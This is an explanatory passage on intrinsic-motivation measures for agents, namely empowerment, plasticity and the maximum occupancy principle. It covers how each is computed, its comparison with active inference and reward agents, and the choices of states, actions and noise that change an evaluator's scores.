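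*Contrastive* estimators, which train a network to distinguish real pairs of actions and outcomes from mismatched ones, have largely replaced these early methods. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* uses this approach and acknowledges that its estimate may be off by an additive constant. A constant error doesn't affect which action ranks best, but it does matter to an evaluator comparing two environments in bits. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) argues that InfoNCE, the usual contrastive score, is not a direct estimate of mutual information.

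*Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) instead computes the information from a learned estimate of how often the agent will occupy each later state. The method needs only recorded behaviour, and the paper uses variational and contrastive estimators as baselines.

Most of these networks don't estimate the capacity. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) observe that modern skill-learning methods maximise effective empowerment, the information that a particular set of learned behaviours carries. They know of no method that maximises the capacity version at scale when states are continuous and have many dimensions.

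### Sensitivity to weak pushes

Tiomkin and colleagues found a case in which the capacity is easy to compute, even for long horizons. They assume that the agent's pushes are small compared with the forces already acting on the system. The resulting change in its later state is then approximately proportional to the pushes:

$$\Delta x = F\,a + \text{noise}.$$

Each entry of the matrix F gives the change in one part of the later state per unit of one earlier push. Tiomkin and colleagues obtain F by differentiating the equations of motion along the path the system would take if the agent did nothing.

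A standard operation, singular value decomposition, splits F into independent directions. Each direction acts as a separate channel with Gaussian noise, and the capacities of such channels add up:

$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{P_1+P_2+\dots=P}\;\tfrac12\sum_i \log_2(1+g_iP_i).$$

Here g_i is the factor by which the dynamics amplify the power of a push in direction i, relative to the noise. P is the total power available to the agent, and P_i is the part it uses in direction i. Without a limit on P, the agent could push arbitrarily hard relative to the noise, and its empowerment would be infinite.

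The best division of power follows a rule called *water-filling*. All the power goes to the direction with the highest gain until the next direction offers an equal return, and the two then share any further power. As a result, changing the total power can reverse the ranking of two states. Suppose state A has gains of 4 and 1, and state B has a gain of 2.5 in both directions. With a total power of 0.5, A has an empowerment of 0.79 bits and B has 0.70. With a power of 2.75, A has 2.00 bits and B has 2.15.

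Salge and colleagues report such an inversion for a pendulum. With a weak motor, the pendulum's empowerment was low when it hung straight down. With a stronger motor, a new ridge of high empowerment appeared at that position, and a controller designed to increase empowerment left the pendulum hanging there. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) applies the same Gaussian method to groups of agents.

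The linear formula also allows other choices of which actions to count and which later states to observe. Tiomkin and colleagues call the result *generalised empowerment*. It includes three measures as special cases:

| Measure | Actions counted | States observed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary empowerment | Every action up to the horizon | The final state |
| "Kicked" causal entropic forcing | The first action | Every state up to the horizon |
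| Control Lyapunov exponents | The first action | One state in the distant future |

A *Lyapunov exponent* is the rate at which two almost identical starting states drift apart, and a positive exponent is a sign of chaos. The control version measures only differences that the agent can produce by pushing. If the effect of a push doubles every second and the observation noise stays fixed, each extra second adds about one bit of empowerment once the effect is well above the noise.

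The kicked version replaces the entropy of future paths with the information those paths carry about the agent's first push. It can avoid Kappen's objection, but only because the observations are noisy. If the agent could see each state perfectly, the first state after the push would already contain all of the path's information about the push, and later amplification would add nothing. With equal noise and equal control everywhere, every state would again have the same value. With noisy observations, amplification makes the push easier to detect, so states where the dynamics are more sensitive have higher value.

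The researchers tested all three versions on a pendulum whose motor was too weak to lift it in one go. At each moment, the controller chose the push that led to the highest value, looking half a second ahead. The controller swung the pendulum back and forth until it stood upright, which took about 13 seconds with ordinary empowerment and about 10 with each of the others. Tiny pushes then kept it there. Ordinary empowerment also raised a pole on a cart and a double pendulum with a motor only at its middle joint.

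As the simulation's time step shrank, the empowerment of the upright state converged to a fixed value, whereas path entropy goes to minus infinity in the same limit. However, the controller knew the equations of motion from the start, and all three tasks have a goal state that is highly sensitive to small pushes.

### Why the maximiser seeks the middle and the upright pole

A *greedy* empowerment maximiser picks the action that leads to the highest expected empowerment in the next state. In an empty room, it moves away from the walls, since actions that run into a wall add no new outcomes. It ends up in the middle if the horizon is long enough for the walls to matter but too short for the agent to reach the whole room.

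Control over a pole's angle depends on whether gravity amplifies or counteracts a push. When a small nudge starts a one-metre pendulum falling from upright, gravity speeds it up, but when the same nudge starts a hanging pendulum swinging, gravity slows it down. After half a second, the upright pendulum has moved about 2.3 times as far as the hanging one. If both movements are well above the noise, an agent has about 1.2 more bits of control over the upright pendulum's angle.

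In a maze, a greedy agent can get stuck at the first cell that is better than its neighbours. Salge and colleagues explain that a greedy controller can still get the pendulum upright because momentum carries the pendulum through regions of low empowerment, where the controller can only choose the least bad option, and on to better ones. They leave open which systems have this property.

Ji and colleagues proved a more general result about why empowerment favours central states. Their version lets the agent react to what happens along the way and uses a discount factor instead of a fixed number of steps. For each starting state, consider all the probability distributions over later states that the agent could bring about, and then find the single forecast that comes as close as possible to all of them. The empowerment of the starting state equals the distance from this forecast to the farthest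 distribution. (The distance is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, the average number of extra bits needed to describe outcomes with the wrong forecast.)

The most empowered state need not be in the physical centre of a room. In one grid, a key gave access to areas that were otherwise closed, and the agent went up a hallway to fetch it before moving to the middle. In another, a wall with a narrow door divided the room. With γ = 0.5, empowerment was high at the door and in the middle of each half. With γ = 0.95, it was highest around the door, where the choice of direction most affects where the agent ends up.

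Ji and colleagues also examined whether such states prepare an agent for unknown goals. They gave every state an independent random reward and let the agent pick the best of its learned behaviours. The expected reward was at least about half the mutual information between the behaviours and the later states, measured in nats (1 bit is about 0.69 nats).

This guaranteed minimum gives some support to the idea that empowerment tracks success across many goals, but a state with more empowerment can still have a lower expected reward. In one counterexample, an agent that could reliably reach either of two states had more empowerment than one that could reach three states less reliably, yet the second had the higher expected reward. With continuous states, empowerment can grow without limit while the agent gains almost nothing, because its behaviours lead to places that are distinguishable but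 very close together. The guarantee also fails if rewards favour some states over others, which seems likely for most goals people care about.

### Plasticity: the influence that runs the other way

The original definition makes an agent choose all its actions in advance, but most agents look before each step. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore let every action depend on what has happened so far. Ordinary mutual information would then give an agent credit for observations that influenced it, because mutual information is the same in both directions. They use *directed information* instead, which James Massey introduced in 1990. For actions A and observations O, it is

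$$I(A\to O)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(A_1,\dots,A_i;\,O_i\mid O_1,\dots,O_{i-1}).$$

Each term measures what the actions so far reveal about the newest observation, beyond what the earlier observations already revealed.

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) also measures the flow of information in the opposite direction, from observations to later actions, and calls it the agent's *plasticity*. An agent that ignores what it observes has zero plasticity. The paper defines an agent and an environment as the same kind of object, a rule that turns a history into the next signal. Swapping their names therefore proves that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and that the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. If Alice and Bob are playing poker, for example, Alice's influence on Bob equals how much Bob responds to her.

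There is also a trade-off between the two influences, because together they make up all the information that the agent's actions and observations share, and this total is limited. If an agent takes ten binary actions and receives ten binary observations, its empowerment and plasticity over that period can't add up to more than 10 bits. If the agent completely controls what it observes, its empowerment is the full 10 bits and its plasticity is zero, so nothing it observes can change its actions.

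The mirror result concerns one agent with one way of behaving, so its empowerment is close to effective empowerment rather than a capacity. Plasticity therefore looks like a useful second measurement for an evaluator. An agent that presses buttons at random can have high effective empowerment if each button lights its own lamp, but its plasticity is zero. Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent only if both quantities are above zero.

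Plasticity is zero for every agent in a deterministic environment, because the agent's own actions determine everything it will see. A robot that looks before each step across a dry floor therefore gets the same score as one that steps at random. Abel and colleagues suggest measuring the influence of observations on an agent's memory or beliefs instead. For example, an agent that can remember only its last five observations may be unable to predict what a deterministic environment will do next.

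## Measuring long-run occupancy of actions and states

The maximum occupancy principle measures variety in an agent's actions as well as in the states that follow. Four buttons that do nothing can therefore add a lot to an agent's value under this principle, though they add nothing to its empowerment. The principle also uses a discount factor instead of a fixed horizon.

### The return

Suppose an agent in state s takes action a, which its policy gives probability π(a|s), and the world then moves to state s′ with probability p(s′|s,a). Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues reward the agent more if the action was improbable, and more again if the transition was. Over a whole path, the discounted total is

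$$R = -\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\alpha\ln\pi(a_t\mid s_t)+\beta\ln p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\big].$$

The weight α on actions must be positive, but the weight β on transitions can be zero. The agent earns 2.3α for an action that its policy takes one time in ten and nothing for an action that it always takes.

The average of −ln(probability) is entropy, so the expected return from a state is a discounted sum of entropies:

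$$V_\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\alpha H(A\mid s_t)+\beta H(S'\mid s_t,a_t)\big)\Big].$$

With natural logarithms, this *value* comes out in nats instead of bits.

How "improbable" an action or state is depends on the policy and the environment, not on the agent's history. An agent that has flipped a coin in the same cell a thousand times earns as much reward for the next flip as for the first. The principle therefore doesn't reward novelty, and an agent can "occupy" many paths without going anywhere new.

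### Which assumption does the work

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues derive the logarithm from four conditions. Let C(p) be the occupancy gained from a step of probability p, where p combines the probabilities of the action and of the state it leads to.

1. The gain depends only on p.
2. A less probable step brings a larger gain.
3. The gain changes smoothly with p.
4. Occupancy is additive: the average gain from a two-step path equals the average gain from its first step plus the average gain from its second.

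They prove that only C(p) = −k ln p, with k positive, meets all four conditions. If two steps of probability 1 follow one another, additivity requires C(1) = C(1) + C(1), so C(1) is zero. If a step of probability t leads to n equally likely branches, additivity requires C(t/n) = C(t) + C(1/n). A smooth function that turns products into sums in this way must be a logarithm.

Additivity excludes C(p) = 1 − p, which meets the other three conditions. Under this function, one fair coin flip is worth ½ on average. Two flips produce four paths of probability ¼, worth ¾ on average, but adding the flips separately gives 1. With the logarithm, two flips are worth ln 4, which is twice ln 2, the value of one flip.

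Additivity selects the logarithm, but variety counts as good only because condition 2 fixes the sign of k. If condition 2 were reversed, the same proof would yield an agent that makes itself as predictable as possible. Condition 1 rules out ordinary rewards, which also add up over time, because they depend on which state the agent reaches. It also means that a fork between two neighbouring cells counts as much as a fork between two continents.

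*How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (2026), a review from Moreno-Bote's group, defends additivity because it treats every moment alike and removes the need to choose an arbitrary horizon. The mutual information between a path of actions and a path of states is not additive, as a counterexample from Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues shows. An agent takes one fixed action and then lands at random in state 1 or state 2. In state 1 it chooses between two actions with equal probability, and in state 2 it always takes a third. The mutual information over the whole path is 1 bit more than the sum over the steps, because the later action reveals which state the agent landed in.

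That extra bit measures the agent's response to the world rather than its influence on it. Directed information excludes it and adds up step by step when the policy depends only on the present state. The argument therefore counts against one way of measuring control over a path, not all of them.

Most of the experiments also depart from the theorem. The theorem gives actions and transitions the same weight, since p multiplies their probabilities together. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues then generalise the measure to allow unequal weights, which gives up condition 1, and most of their experiments use α = 1 and β = 0. This makes no difference when each action has only one possible result, but otherwise these experiments use a different quantity from the one the proof singles out.

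### Solving for the best policy

Because the return is additive, the value of a state can be written in terms of the values of the states that might come next. This is a *Bellman equation*, the standard tool for planning over many steps. First give each action a score, made up of the entropy of its result and the discounted average value of the next state:

$$Q(s,a)=\beta H(S'\mid s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s').$$

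The highest value that any policy can achieve, and the policy that achieves it, are then

$$V^*(s)=\alpha\ln\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha},\qquad \pi^*(a\mid s)=e^{(Q(s,a)-V^*(s))/\alpha}.$$

The agent takes every available action with a nonzero probability that rises exponentially with the action's score. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues note that the policy depends only on the ratio β/α.

V* appears on both sides of the equation, so it has to be found by iteration. The procedure starts with a value of zero for every state, computes new values from the equation, and repeats the calculation with those values until they stop changing. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that it converges to the equation's only solution from any starting values.

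If a state has four actions that all lead back to it, and α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.9, the first three rounds give values of 1.39, 2.63 and 3.76. The final value satisfies V = ln 4 + 0.9V, so V = ln 4/0.1 ≈ 13.9. An absorbing state has only one action, so V = ln 1 + 0.9V, which gives V = 0.

At a fork, one action leads the agent to the four-action state and the other to the absorbing state. Their scores are 12.48 and 0, so the agent chooses survival with odds of 262,144 to 1, even though it receives no reward for surviving. But with γ = 0.5, the odds are only 4 to 1, and the agent takes the fatal action on one visit in five.

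The 2026 review contrasts this with an infinite penalty for dying, which would drive an agent as far from danger as possible and make its behaviour deterministic. An occupancy agent instead varies its behaviour as much as is reasonably safe. In a deterministic environment, as γ approaches 1, it becomes almost equally likely to take any long path that avoids absorbing states. Mann and Garnett interpreted causal path entropy in much the same way.

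### Buttons that do nothing

The agent has no control in the state with value 13.9, since all four actions have the same result. If a designer duplicates every action, the value rises by half, to ln 8/0.1 = 20.8, although the agent can do nothing new.

A common alternative is to measure entropy relative to a *default policy* π₀, which replaces H(A|s) with

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\ln\frac{\pi_0(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}.$$

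If the default gives every available action the same probability, this equals H(A|s) minus the logarithm of the number of available actions. Its maximum is zero, which an agent reaches in any state by choosing uniformly at random among those actions.

| State (α = 1, β = 0, γ = 0.9) | Occupancy value | Value relative to a uniform default | One-step empowerment (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four actions that all return to it | 13.9 | 0 | 0 |
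| Eight actions that all return to it | 20.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Four actions that lead to four different states of the same kind | 13.9 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Absorbing state | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Relative entropy removes the bonus for duplicates, but it also removes the preference for states with many actions, including the preference for being alive. When Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues simulated an agent with this objective, it soon died.

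The preference returns if the default policy covers the same list of actions everywhere, even in absorbing states. A dead agent would then lose ln 4 at every step for options it no longer has. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues find this hard to justify, because the default policy would be assigning probability to impossible actions. But their own approach is also sensitive to the list of actions. The agent's behaviour changed when they gave it nine actions in every living state instead of removing moves into walls.

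### Staying alive with and without variety

In most of the experiments, an occupancy agent competes with a *reward agent* that earns 1 for each step it is alive and 0 once it is dead. An agent that simply maximised this reward would tend to repeat the same few actions, so it would lose any contest of variety by default. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues therefore made it act at random with probability ε and take its best action otherwise. (It plans with these random actions in mind.)

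A higher ε makes the reward agent's behavior more varied but also shortens its life. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues chose the ε at which it lived about as long on average as the occupancy agent, so it acted about as randomly as it could without dying sooner than that agent.

The simplest test used four connected rooms of 25 cells each, with food in one corner of every room. Both agents could move in eight directions or stay put. They could store at most 100 units of energy, used one unit per step, and died when they ran out. The reward agent also earned a tiny bonus for reaching food. Matching the two agents' lifetimes required an ε of 0.45.

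Over 50,000 steps, the occupancy agent used all four rooms and visited every cell unless the food provided very little energy. The reward agent spent most of its time near one food source. An agent that always acted at random starved before it had seen much of the arena. When the occupancy agent was low on energy, it went almost straight to the food.

In another experiment, a mouse shared an arena with a cat. The arena had one food source, an obstacle in the middle and a refuge that the cat could not enter. The cat's movements were partly random but usually towards the mouse. The occupancy mouse learned to lure the cat around the obstacle, which left the food unguarded. About half of the occupancy mouse's rotations were clockwise, compared with about 90% for the reward mouse (ε = 0.06). The occupancy mouse kept away from the cat when it had plenty of energy and risked capture when it was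 close to starving.

The difference in rotations is less impressive than it sounds. A reward maximiser takes the better of two routes even if the difference in value is tiny, so the 90% may reflect a slight advantage on one side rather than an inability to go the other way. A more informative test would block the clockwise route to see which mouse coped better, but the experiments did not include one.

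In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, an agent died when the pole tilted more than 36 degrees or the cart hit the end of its track. The reward agent held the pole nearly upright, while the occupancy agent swung it from side to side, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call dancing. Their main comparison set ε to zero, but the reward agent's behavior still varied little in a supplementary test with matched lifetimes.

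Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also trained a simulated four-legged robot using a standard learning algorithm with its reward set to zero. The robot's only constraint was that it died if its body came too close to the ground or rose too high. It learned to stay on its feet, walk, jump and spin, while the reward robot mostly stood still. In a version with a food source and limited energy, the occupancy robots tended to reach the food sooner than the reward robots, then wandered away from it. The researchers trained five robots of each kind but excluded one reward robot from the analysis because it often failed to find the food.

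These experiments show that an agent can look purposeful without a reward for any particular purpose. The occupancy agent sensibly acts at random where it is safe and decisively where it is not, while the reward agent takes random actions at the same rate everywhere. This fixed rate handicaps the reward agent, so the comparison does not show how varied a survival-seeking agent's behaviour could be if it chose when to act at random.

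Such an agent already exists in *maximum-entropy reinforcement learning*, which adds an entropy bonus to an ordinary reward. With β = 0, the occupancy principle is the same method with the reward set to zero, as Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that the reward is unnecessary. An occupancy agent eats often if its energy store is small and mostly ignores food if the store is large, so changing the store's size has much the same effect as changing a reward for eating.

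### A fence and a pet

Only a few experiments gave weight to transitions. In one, an agent shared a 5 by 5 arena with a pet that moved at random. A fence down the middle stopped the pet but not the agent, and the agent could open or close the fence with a lever in one corner.

With β = 0, the fence was open about half the time, because the agent valued the lever only as one more action to take. With β = 1, it was open nearly all the time. The pet's position was part of the agent's state, so giving the pet more room to move made the next state harder to predict, which increased the agent's reward. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe this as a basic form of altruism.

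The agent would have done the same for a bouncing ball, because its reward depends on how unpredictably the other object moves, not on whether that object benefits from moving. For the same reason, agents with a positive β are drawn towards noise, which complicates any comparison between environments.

### Against empowerment and the free energy principle

According to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's *free energy principle*, organisms act to stay in the states they expect to be in, such as a healthy body temperature. Under *active inference*, the principle's account of how they choose actions, an agent prefers actions that lead to its expected or desired states and reduce its uncertainty about the world.

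Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested active inference and empowerment in the four rooms and on the cart. The empowerment agent went back and forth between the middle of a room and the food, and it kept the pole close to upright. The active inference agent settled at the food in the rooms and avoided large pole angles on the cart. Both agents were far more predictable than the occupancy agent.

Some of this follows from the definitions. The empowerment agent was greedy, so it acted at random only to break ties. In the rooms, it looked only five steps ahead, whereas the occupancy agent's discount factor of 0.99 gave an event 100 steps away more than a third of its full weight. For active inference, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that the best policy is deterministic except for ties. They also prove that discounted active inference is equivalent to their reward agent if the agent has no preference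 among living states and each action has only one possible result. Under those conditions, comparing the occupancy agent with active inference is equivalent to comparing it with the reward agent.

The philosopher Alex Kiefer disputes whether these tests were fair in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025). Kiefer points out that the agents could see the whole state of the world, which left active inference no uncertainty to reduce. Kiefer also argues that a full treatment of active inference does maximise the entropy of the agent's policies, within constraints. *Decision, Inference, and Information* describes active inference in the same way. The determinism would then come from the particular formula that Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested, not from the theory as a whole.

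*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* answers part of this criticism with a test in which the agents can't see everything. Food comes and goes in two opposite corners of a 5 by 5 grid, and an agent learns whether a corner has food only by going there. The active inference agent has an adjustable level of randomness. As its choices became less random, it lived longer but explored less, and the entropy of the positions it visited fell from 2.7 to 0.7 nats. (An even spread over all 25 cells would give 3.2.)

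At one setting, the two agents acted about equally randomly and survived about equally long, but the occupancy agent travelled between the food sources 13.3 times per thousand steps and the active inference agent 3.8 times. The active inference agent did not match the occupancy agent's coverage of the grid at any setting.

This comparison is better evidence than the earlier ones because a difference in the amount of randomness can't explain the result. The setting is still small, and it put empowerment at a clear disadvantage because the agent looked five steps ahead while the food sources were eight steps apart. The researchers left out a ten-step version because it required too much computation.

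The occupancy principle can also approximate empowerment. Setting β to −1 rewards varied actions but penalises unpredictable results. In the slippery corridor, where one step in ten goes the wrong way, this gives 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits per step, the same as one-step empowerment. The approximation works only if different actions have different results. In the state whose four actions all lead back to it, the principle gives 2 bits per step, while empowerment is zero.

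### Is variety a sign of intelligence?

Most of these comparisons score agents on the trait that one of them was built to maximise, so we would expect an agent rewarded for variety to move in more varied ways than one rewarded for staying alive. The more informative result is that it can do so without dying sooner.

*How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* argues for the principle partly from animal behaviour. For example, rats prefer exploring a maze to staying in a home cage with free food, and zebrafish keep moving even where every location is equally rewarding. These findings support occupancy as a description of what animals do, but they don't show that an animal with more varied behaviour is more intelligent.

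The same review describes a paradox it calls the *grand roulette*. A gambler who wants to maximise the entropy of future paths finds a roulette table with a huge number of possible bets and never leaves, so the gambler's behaviour is extremely varied but involves no skill. Even an ordinary wheel with 37 numbers would have a value of (ln 37)/0.1 = 36.1 for an agent that could bet forever at γ = 0.9, more than twice the value of the four-action state.

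An agent that picks its actions uniformly at random gets the highest possible score when nothing in the environment is fatal, every state has the same number of actions, and β = 0, because its action entropy is at the maximum at every step. A chess beginner who chooses at random among 30 legal moves scores 3.4 nats per move, while a grandmaster who always plays the best move scores zero. A high score is harder to achieve in a dangerous environment, because a random agent is likely to die and stop accumulating entropy. The score then measures how random an agent can be while staying alive, which requires some competence, but only at survival.

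### The constraint hidden in the states

In Kiefer's account, all three theories maximise entropy under constraints, and they differ in what the constraints are. Empowerment maximises

$$I(A;O)=H(A)-H(A\mid O),$$

where O is what the agent later observes. The agent keeps its actions as varied as possible, provided that the observations still reveal which action it took. Active inference keeps future states open, provided that they fit the agent's model of the kind of thing it is. Occupancy seems to have no such condition.

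Kiefer argues that it does have one, built into the way the modeller divides the world into actions and states. In the simulations, a dead agent has one action and a fixed state, so its entropy is zero. A real body decays, and its molecules disperse into an enormous number of arrangements. If the agent counted that entropy, death ought to attract it. It avoids death only because the modeller has separated it from its surroundings and chosen to measure only its own repertoire of actions and states.

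For example, suppose a dead agent has one action, but its remains drift at random among 16 equally likely states at every step. With α = β = 1 and γ = 0.9, being dead is worth ln 16/0.1 = 27.7, while being alive with four deterministic actions at every step is worth 13.9. If β is set to zero, the value of being dead returns to zero, but the agent then has no reason to open the fence for its pet, and the measure is no longer the one that the four conditions determine.

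The Barcelona group now partly accepts this view. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* cites Kiefer's distinction between an explicit constraint in active inference and an implicit one in occupancy, and describes both theories as combining a pressure to explore with a pressure to survive. In its grid, every living state has the same five actions and β is zero. The agent seeks food only because the rules leave it a single action when it has no energy.

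An evaluator who computes occupancy must also write such rules, and small choices in the software can change the result completely. For example, if a robot with a flat battery can still send four commands that have no effect, its value at γ = 0.9 is 13.9, the same as that of a robot with a full battery and four directions to move in.

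## Fixing the states, actions, noise and horizon before comparing

Consider three rooms, each of which offers an agent four actions and a single step. In room A, each action leads to its own cell. In room B, every action leads at random to one of 16 cells. In room C, all four actions lead to the same cell. If the agent chooses uniformly at random, the measures have these values in bits:

| Measure | Room A | Room B | Room C |
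|---|---|---|---|
| State-path entropy | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Action entropy | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Action plus transition entropy | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Empowerment | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Room B has the most open future by state-path entropy and room A has the most open future by empowerment, while action entropy is the same in all three rooms. The rankings differ because the three quantities measure different things. State-path entropy is how uncertain an observer who can't see the agent's choices is about where it will go. Action entropy depends only on how many actions the agent has and how evenly it uses them. Empowerment is how much of the outcome the agent's choice determines.

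*Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* (Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor, 2021) separates the part of the next state's entropy that depends on the action from the part due to the environment's randomness, much as the earlier formula did for whole paths. In room A, all 2 bits depend on the action, while in room B all 4 bits come from the environment's randomness.

When α = β = 1, the occupancy principle rewards the sum of action and transition entropy, which measures how unpredictable the full record of commands and cells is. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn that maximising this sum biases an agent towards actions with uncertain and possibly risky results. For random environments, they recommend using action entropy alone, but action entropy can't distinguish room A from room C.

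An agent's score depends on which measure the evaluator chooses and on how they describe the states, list the actions, treat chance and set the horizon.

### What counts as a different state

In room A, the agent can also switch a lamp on or off as it moves. If the state records only the agent's cell, there are still four outcomes and 2 bits of empowerment, but recording the lamp as well gives eight outcomes and 3 bits. If the lamp has a dimmer with 256 settings and the state records the setting, empowerment rises to 10 bits.

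Describing the outcome in more detail can never lower empowerment, because merging states never adds information about which action the agent took. A developer can therefore try to raise the score by adding detail. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, discuss the same danger for a measure of what an agent has learned about its environment. They recommend treating two versions of the environment as one if the agent's experience would be the same in both, partly to discourage developers from padding the score with irrelevant detail.

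That rule still leaves in many details that an agent can perceive but nobody cares about. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues put it, people care whether a room is clean, not where each dust particle is. The evaluator can exclude such details, and *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* does this with a matrix that selects which components of the future state count. But someone then has to decide which components matter, which brings back a little of the task list that the measure was meant to avoid.

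Evaluators must also choose between the full state of the world and what the agent observes. Using the full state makes scores comparable between agents with different cameras. Observations are what an agent can use, and outside a simulator they may be all an evaluator has. Takahashi and Hayashi use observations by default and ask researchers to flag any use of the full state. The choice can also change which situations rank highest, as it did in the grid with the pushable box.

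Empowerment also depends on how the starting state is described. Suppose a switch controls a fan, but half the time the wiring is reversed. If the state includes the wiring, the agent has 1 bit of control in either case. If the state leaves it out, each switch position is equally likely to leave the fan on or off, so the agent has no control. Salge and colleagues give the general result that average empowerment is highest when the agent knows the exact state, lower or equal when it knows only a rough context, and lowest when it knows neither.

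Text states pose another problem because the same fact can be written as different strings, such as "the door is open" and "the door is not shut". An agent that can leave a note in any of four wordings appears to have 2 bits of control, even if all four mean the same thing. Comparing exact strings is reproducible but counts every rewording as a new future. Merging strings by meaning avoids this, but a person or program has to judge the meaning, and a careless judge might also merge "the door is open" with "the door is unlocked".

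### Duplicate actions and useless buttons

Baram and colleagues use an example with three actions, two of which lead to the same state. An agent that picks each action a third of the time has the highest possible action entropy, 1.58 bits, but it reaches the shared state two-thirds of the time, so the entropy of its next state is 0.92 bits. If it instead picks the action that leads to the other state half the time, and each of the others a quarter of the time, its action entropy falls to 1.5 bits and its next-state entropy rises to the maximum of 1 bit.

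Their remedy is to reward next-state entropy, which in a deterministic environment is the same as merging actions that have the same result. They train a network to guess the action from the states before and after it, so they don't need a model that predicts the next state. If two actions are both plausible guesses, they are duplicates. This works well for single steps, but over a longer horizon, two actions that look the same now may turn out to differ, for example if only one wears down a battery that the state doesn't record.

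The evaluator also decides how finely to divide the controls. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) divided each of a simulated juggling robot's two continuous controls into five settings, which gave 25 actions and a maximum action entropy of 4.64 bits per step. Ten settings per control would have raised the maximum to 6.64 bits without changing the robot. Coarse actions make the calculation easier but can hide skills such as pushing very gently.

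Empowerment ignores exact duplicates, but it counts buttons whose effects are visible but useless. In an example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a robot chooses between two interfaces for a person who has one of four possible goals. One interface is a board of seven toggles unrelated to the goals. The other lets the person reach whichever goal they have. Over three steps, the toggle board offers 9 bits of empowerment, while the useful interface offers 3.70 bits.

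The 9 bits come from counting whole paths. At each of the three steps, the person can flip one of the seven toggles or leave the board as it is, so there are 8³ = 512 possible paths. The original definition counts only final states, which gives the board 64 (6 bits) and the useful interface five (2.32 bits). Counting paths also distinguishes the order and timing of events, which matter in music or a negotiation but not on this board. The board scores higher under both definitions because neither includes what an option is worth to anyone.

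### Whose randomness counts

Researchers who build curious agents call the trouble with chance the *noisy-television problem*. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* tested it in a maze of nine rooms. The agents had to find a goal at the far end, and they earned an extra reward whenever something happened that they had failed to predict. Without a television, they typically learned to reach the goal every time. When the researchers added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel, learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

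According to the study, even an agent with a perfect model would be drawn to the television, because its expected reward would equal the entropy of the transition. In the occupancy principle, β multiplies this same entropy, and occupancy agents with a positive β can likewise be drawn into a room where their moves have random results.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) distinguishes noise that is already in the environment from noise that the agent triggers. A television the agent cannot reach adds nothing to its empowerment. If the television is off and the agent holds the remote, the agent can leave it off or press a button that shows one of 16 pictures at random. Its empowerment is then 1 bit, because it controls whether a picture appears but not which one. An agent that maximised the sum of action and transition entropy over this single step would press the button with probability 16/17.

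The choice of state, in turn, affects what counts as noise. Computer simulations usually generate their random numbers from a *seed*, a starting number that determines all the others. Suppose the seed for room B determines a separate cell for each of the four actions. If the evaluator includes the seed in the starting state, the outcomes are no longer random, and the room's average empowerment rises from 0 to 1.85 bits. Fixing the seed lets the evaluator replay the same moment with different actions and see exactly what changes. But the agent doesn't know the seed, so the score includes control that the agent cannot use.

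An evaluator's ignorance can also look like noise. If a learned model of room A wrongly predicts that each action is equally likely to lead to any of the four cells, the calculated empowerment is zero, although the real room is perfectly controllable. *Active Inference* (2026) calls the value computed from the real transition probabilities *objective empowerment* and the value computed from the agent's beliefs *subjective empowerment*. An agent in room A that believes it is in room C has 2 bits of objective empowerment and zero subjective empowerment. The objective value is suited to comparing situations, while the subjective value may better predict what the agent will try. The same paper notes that researchers typically don't have the real probabilities in large environments.

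Other agents are the hardest case. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues treat the robot as part of the person's environment and average over its actions, so the person's empowerment depends on the robot's policy. Their two interfaces are the same environment with different robot policies. Salge and colleagues report that when several agents share a world, one can sometimes gain empowerment only by reducing another's, though in other cases all of them can have high empowerment. An evaluator can fix the other agents' policies, which makes results repeatable but may give an agent a high score because its opponents are weak. Testing against a range of opponents is fairer but takes more runs.

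Another choice is whether a second agent's options should add to the score or subtract from it. In the occupancy experiment with the fence, the pet's freedom to roam added to the agent's value. In a contest, subtracting the opponent's options makes more sense. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) describes a 1980 Othello program that scored board positions by a weighted sum of several features and learned the weights. It improved greatly when Hibbard added a feature for the number of moves available to the program minus the number available to its opponent. After that, nobody in Hibbard's university department could beat it, and its human opponents often had only one or two legal moves.

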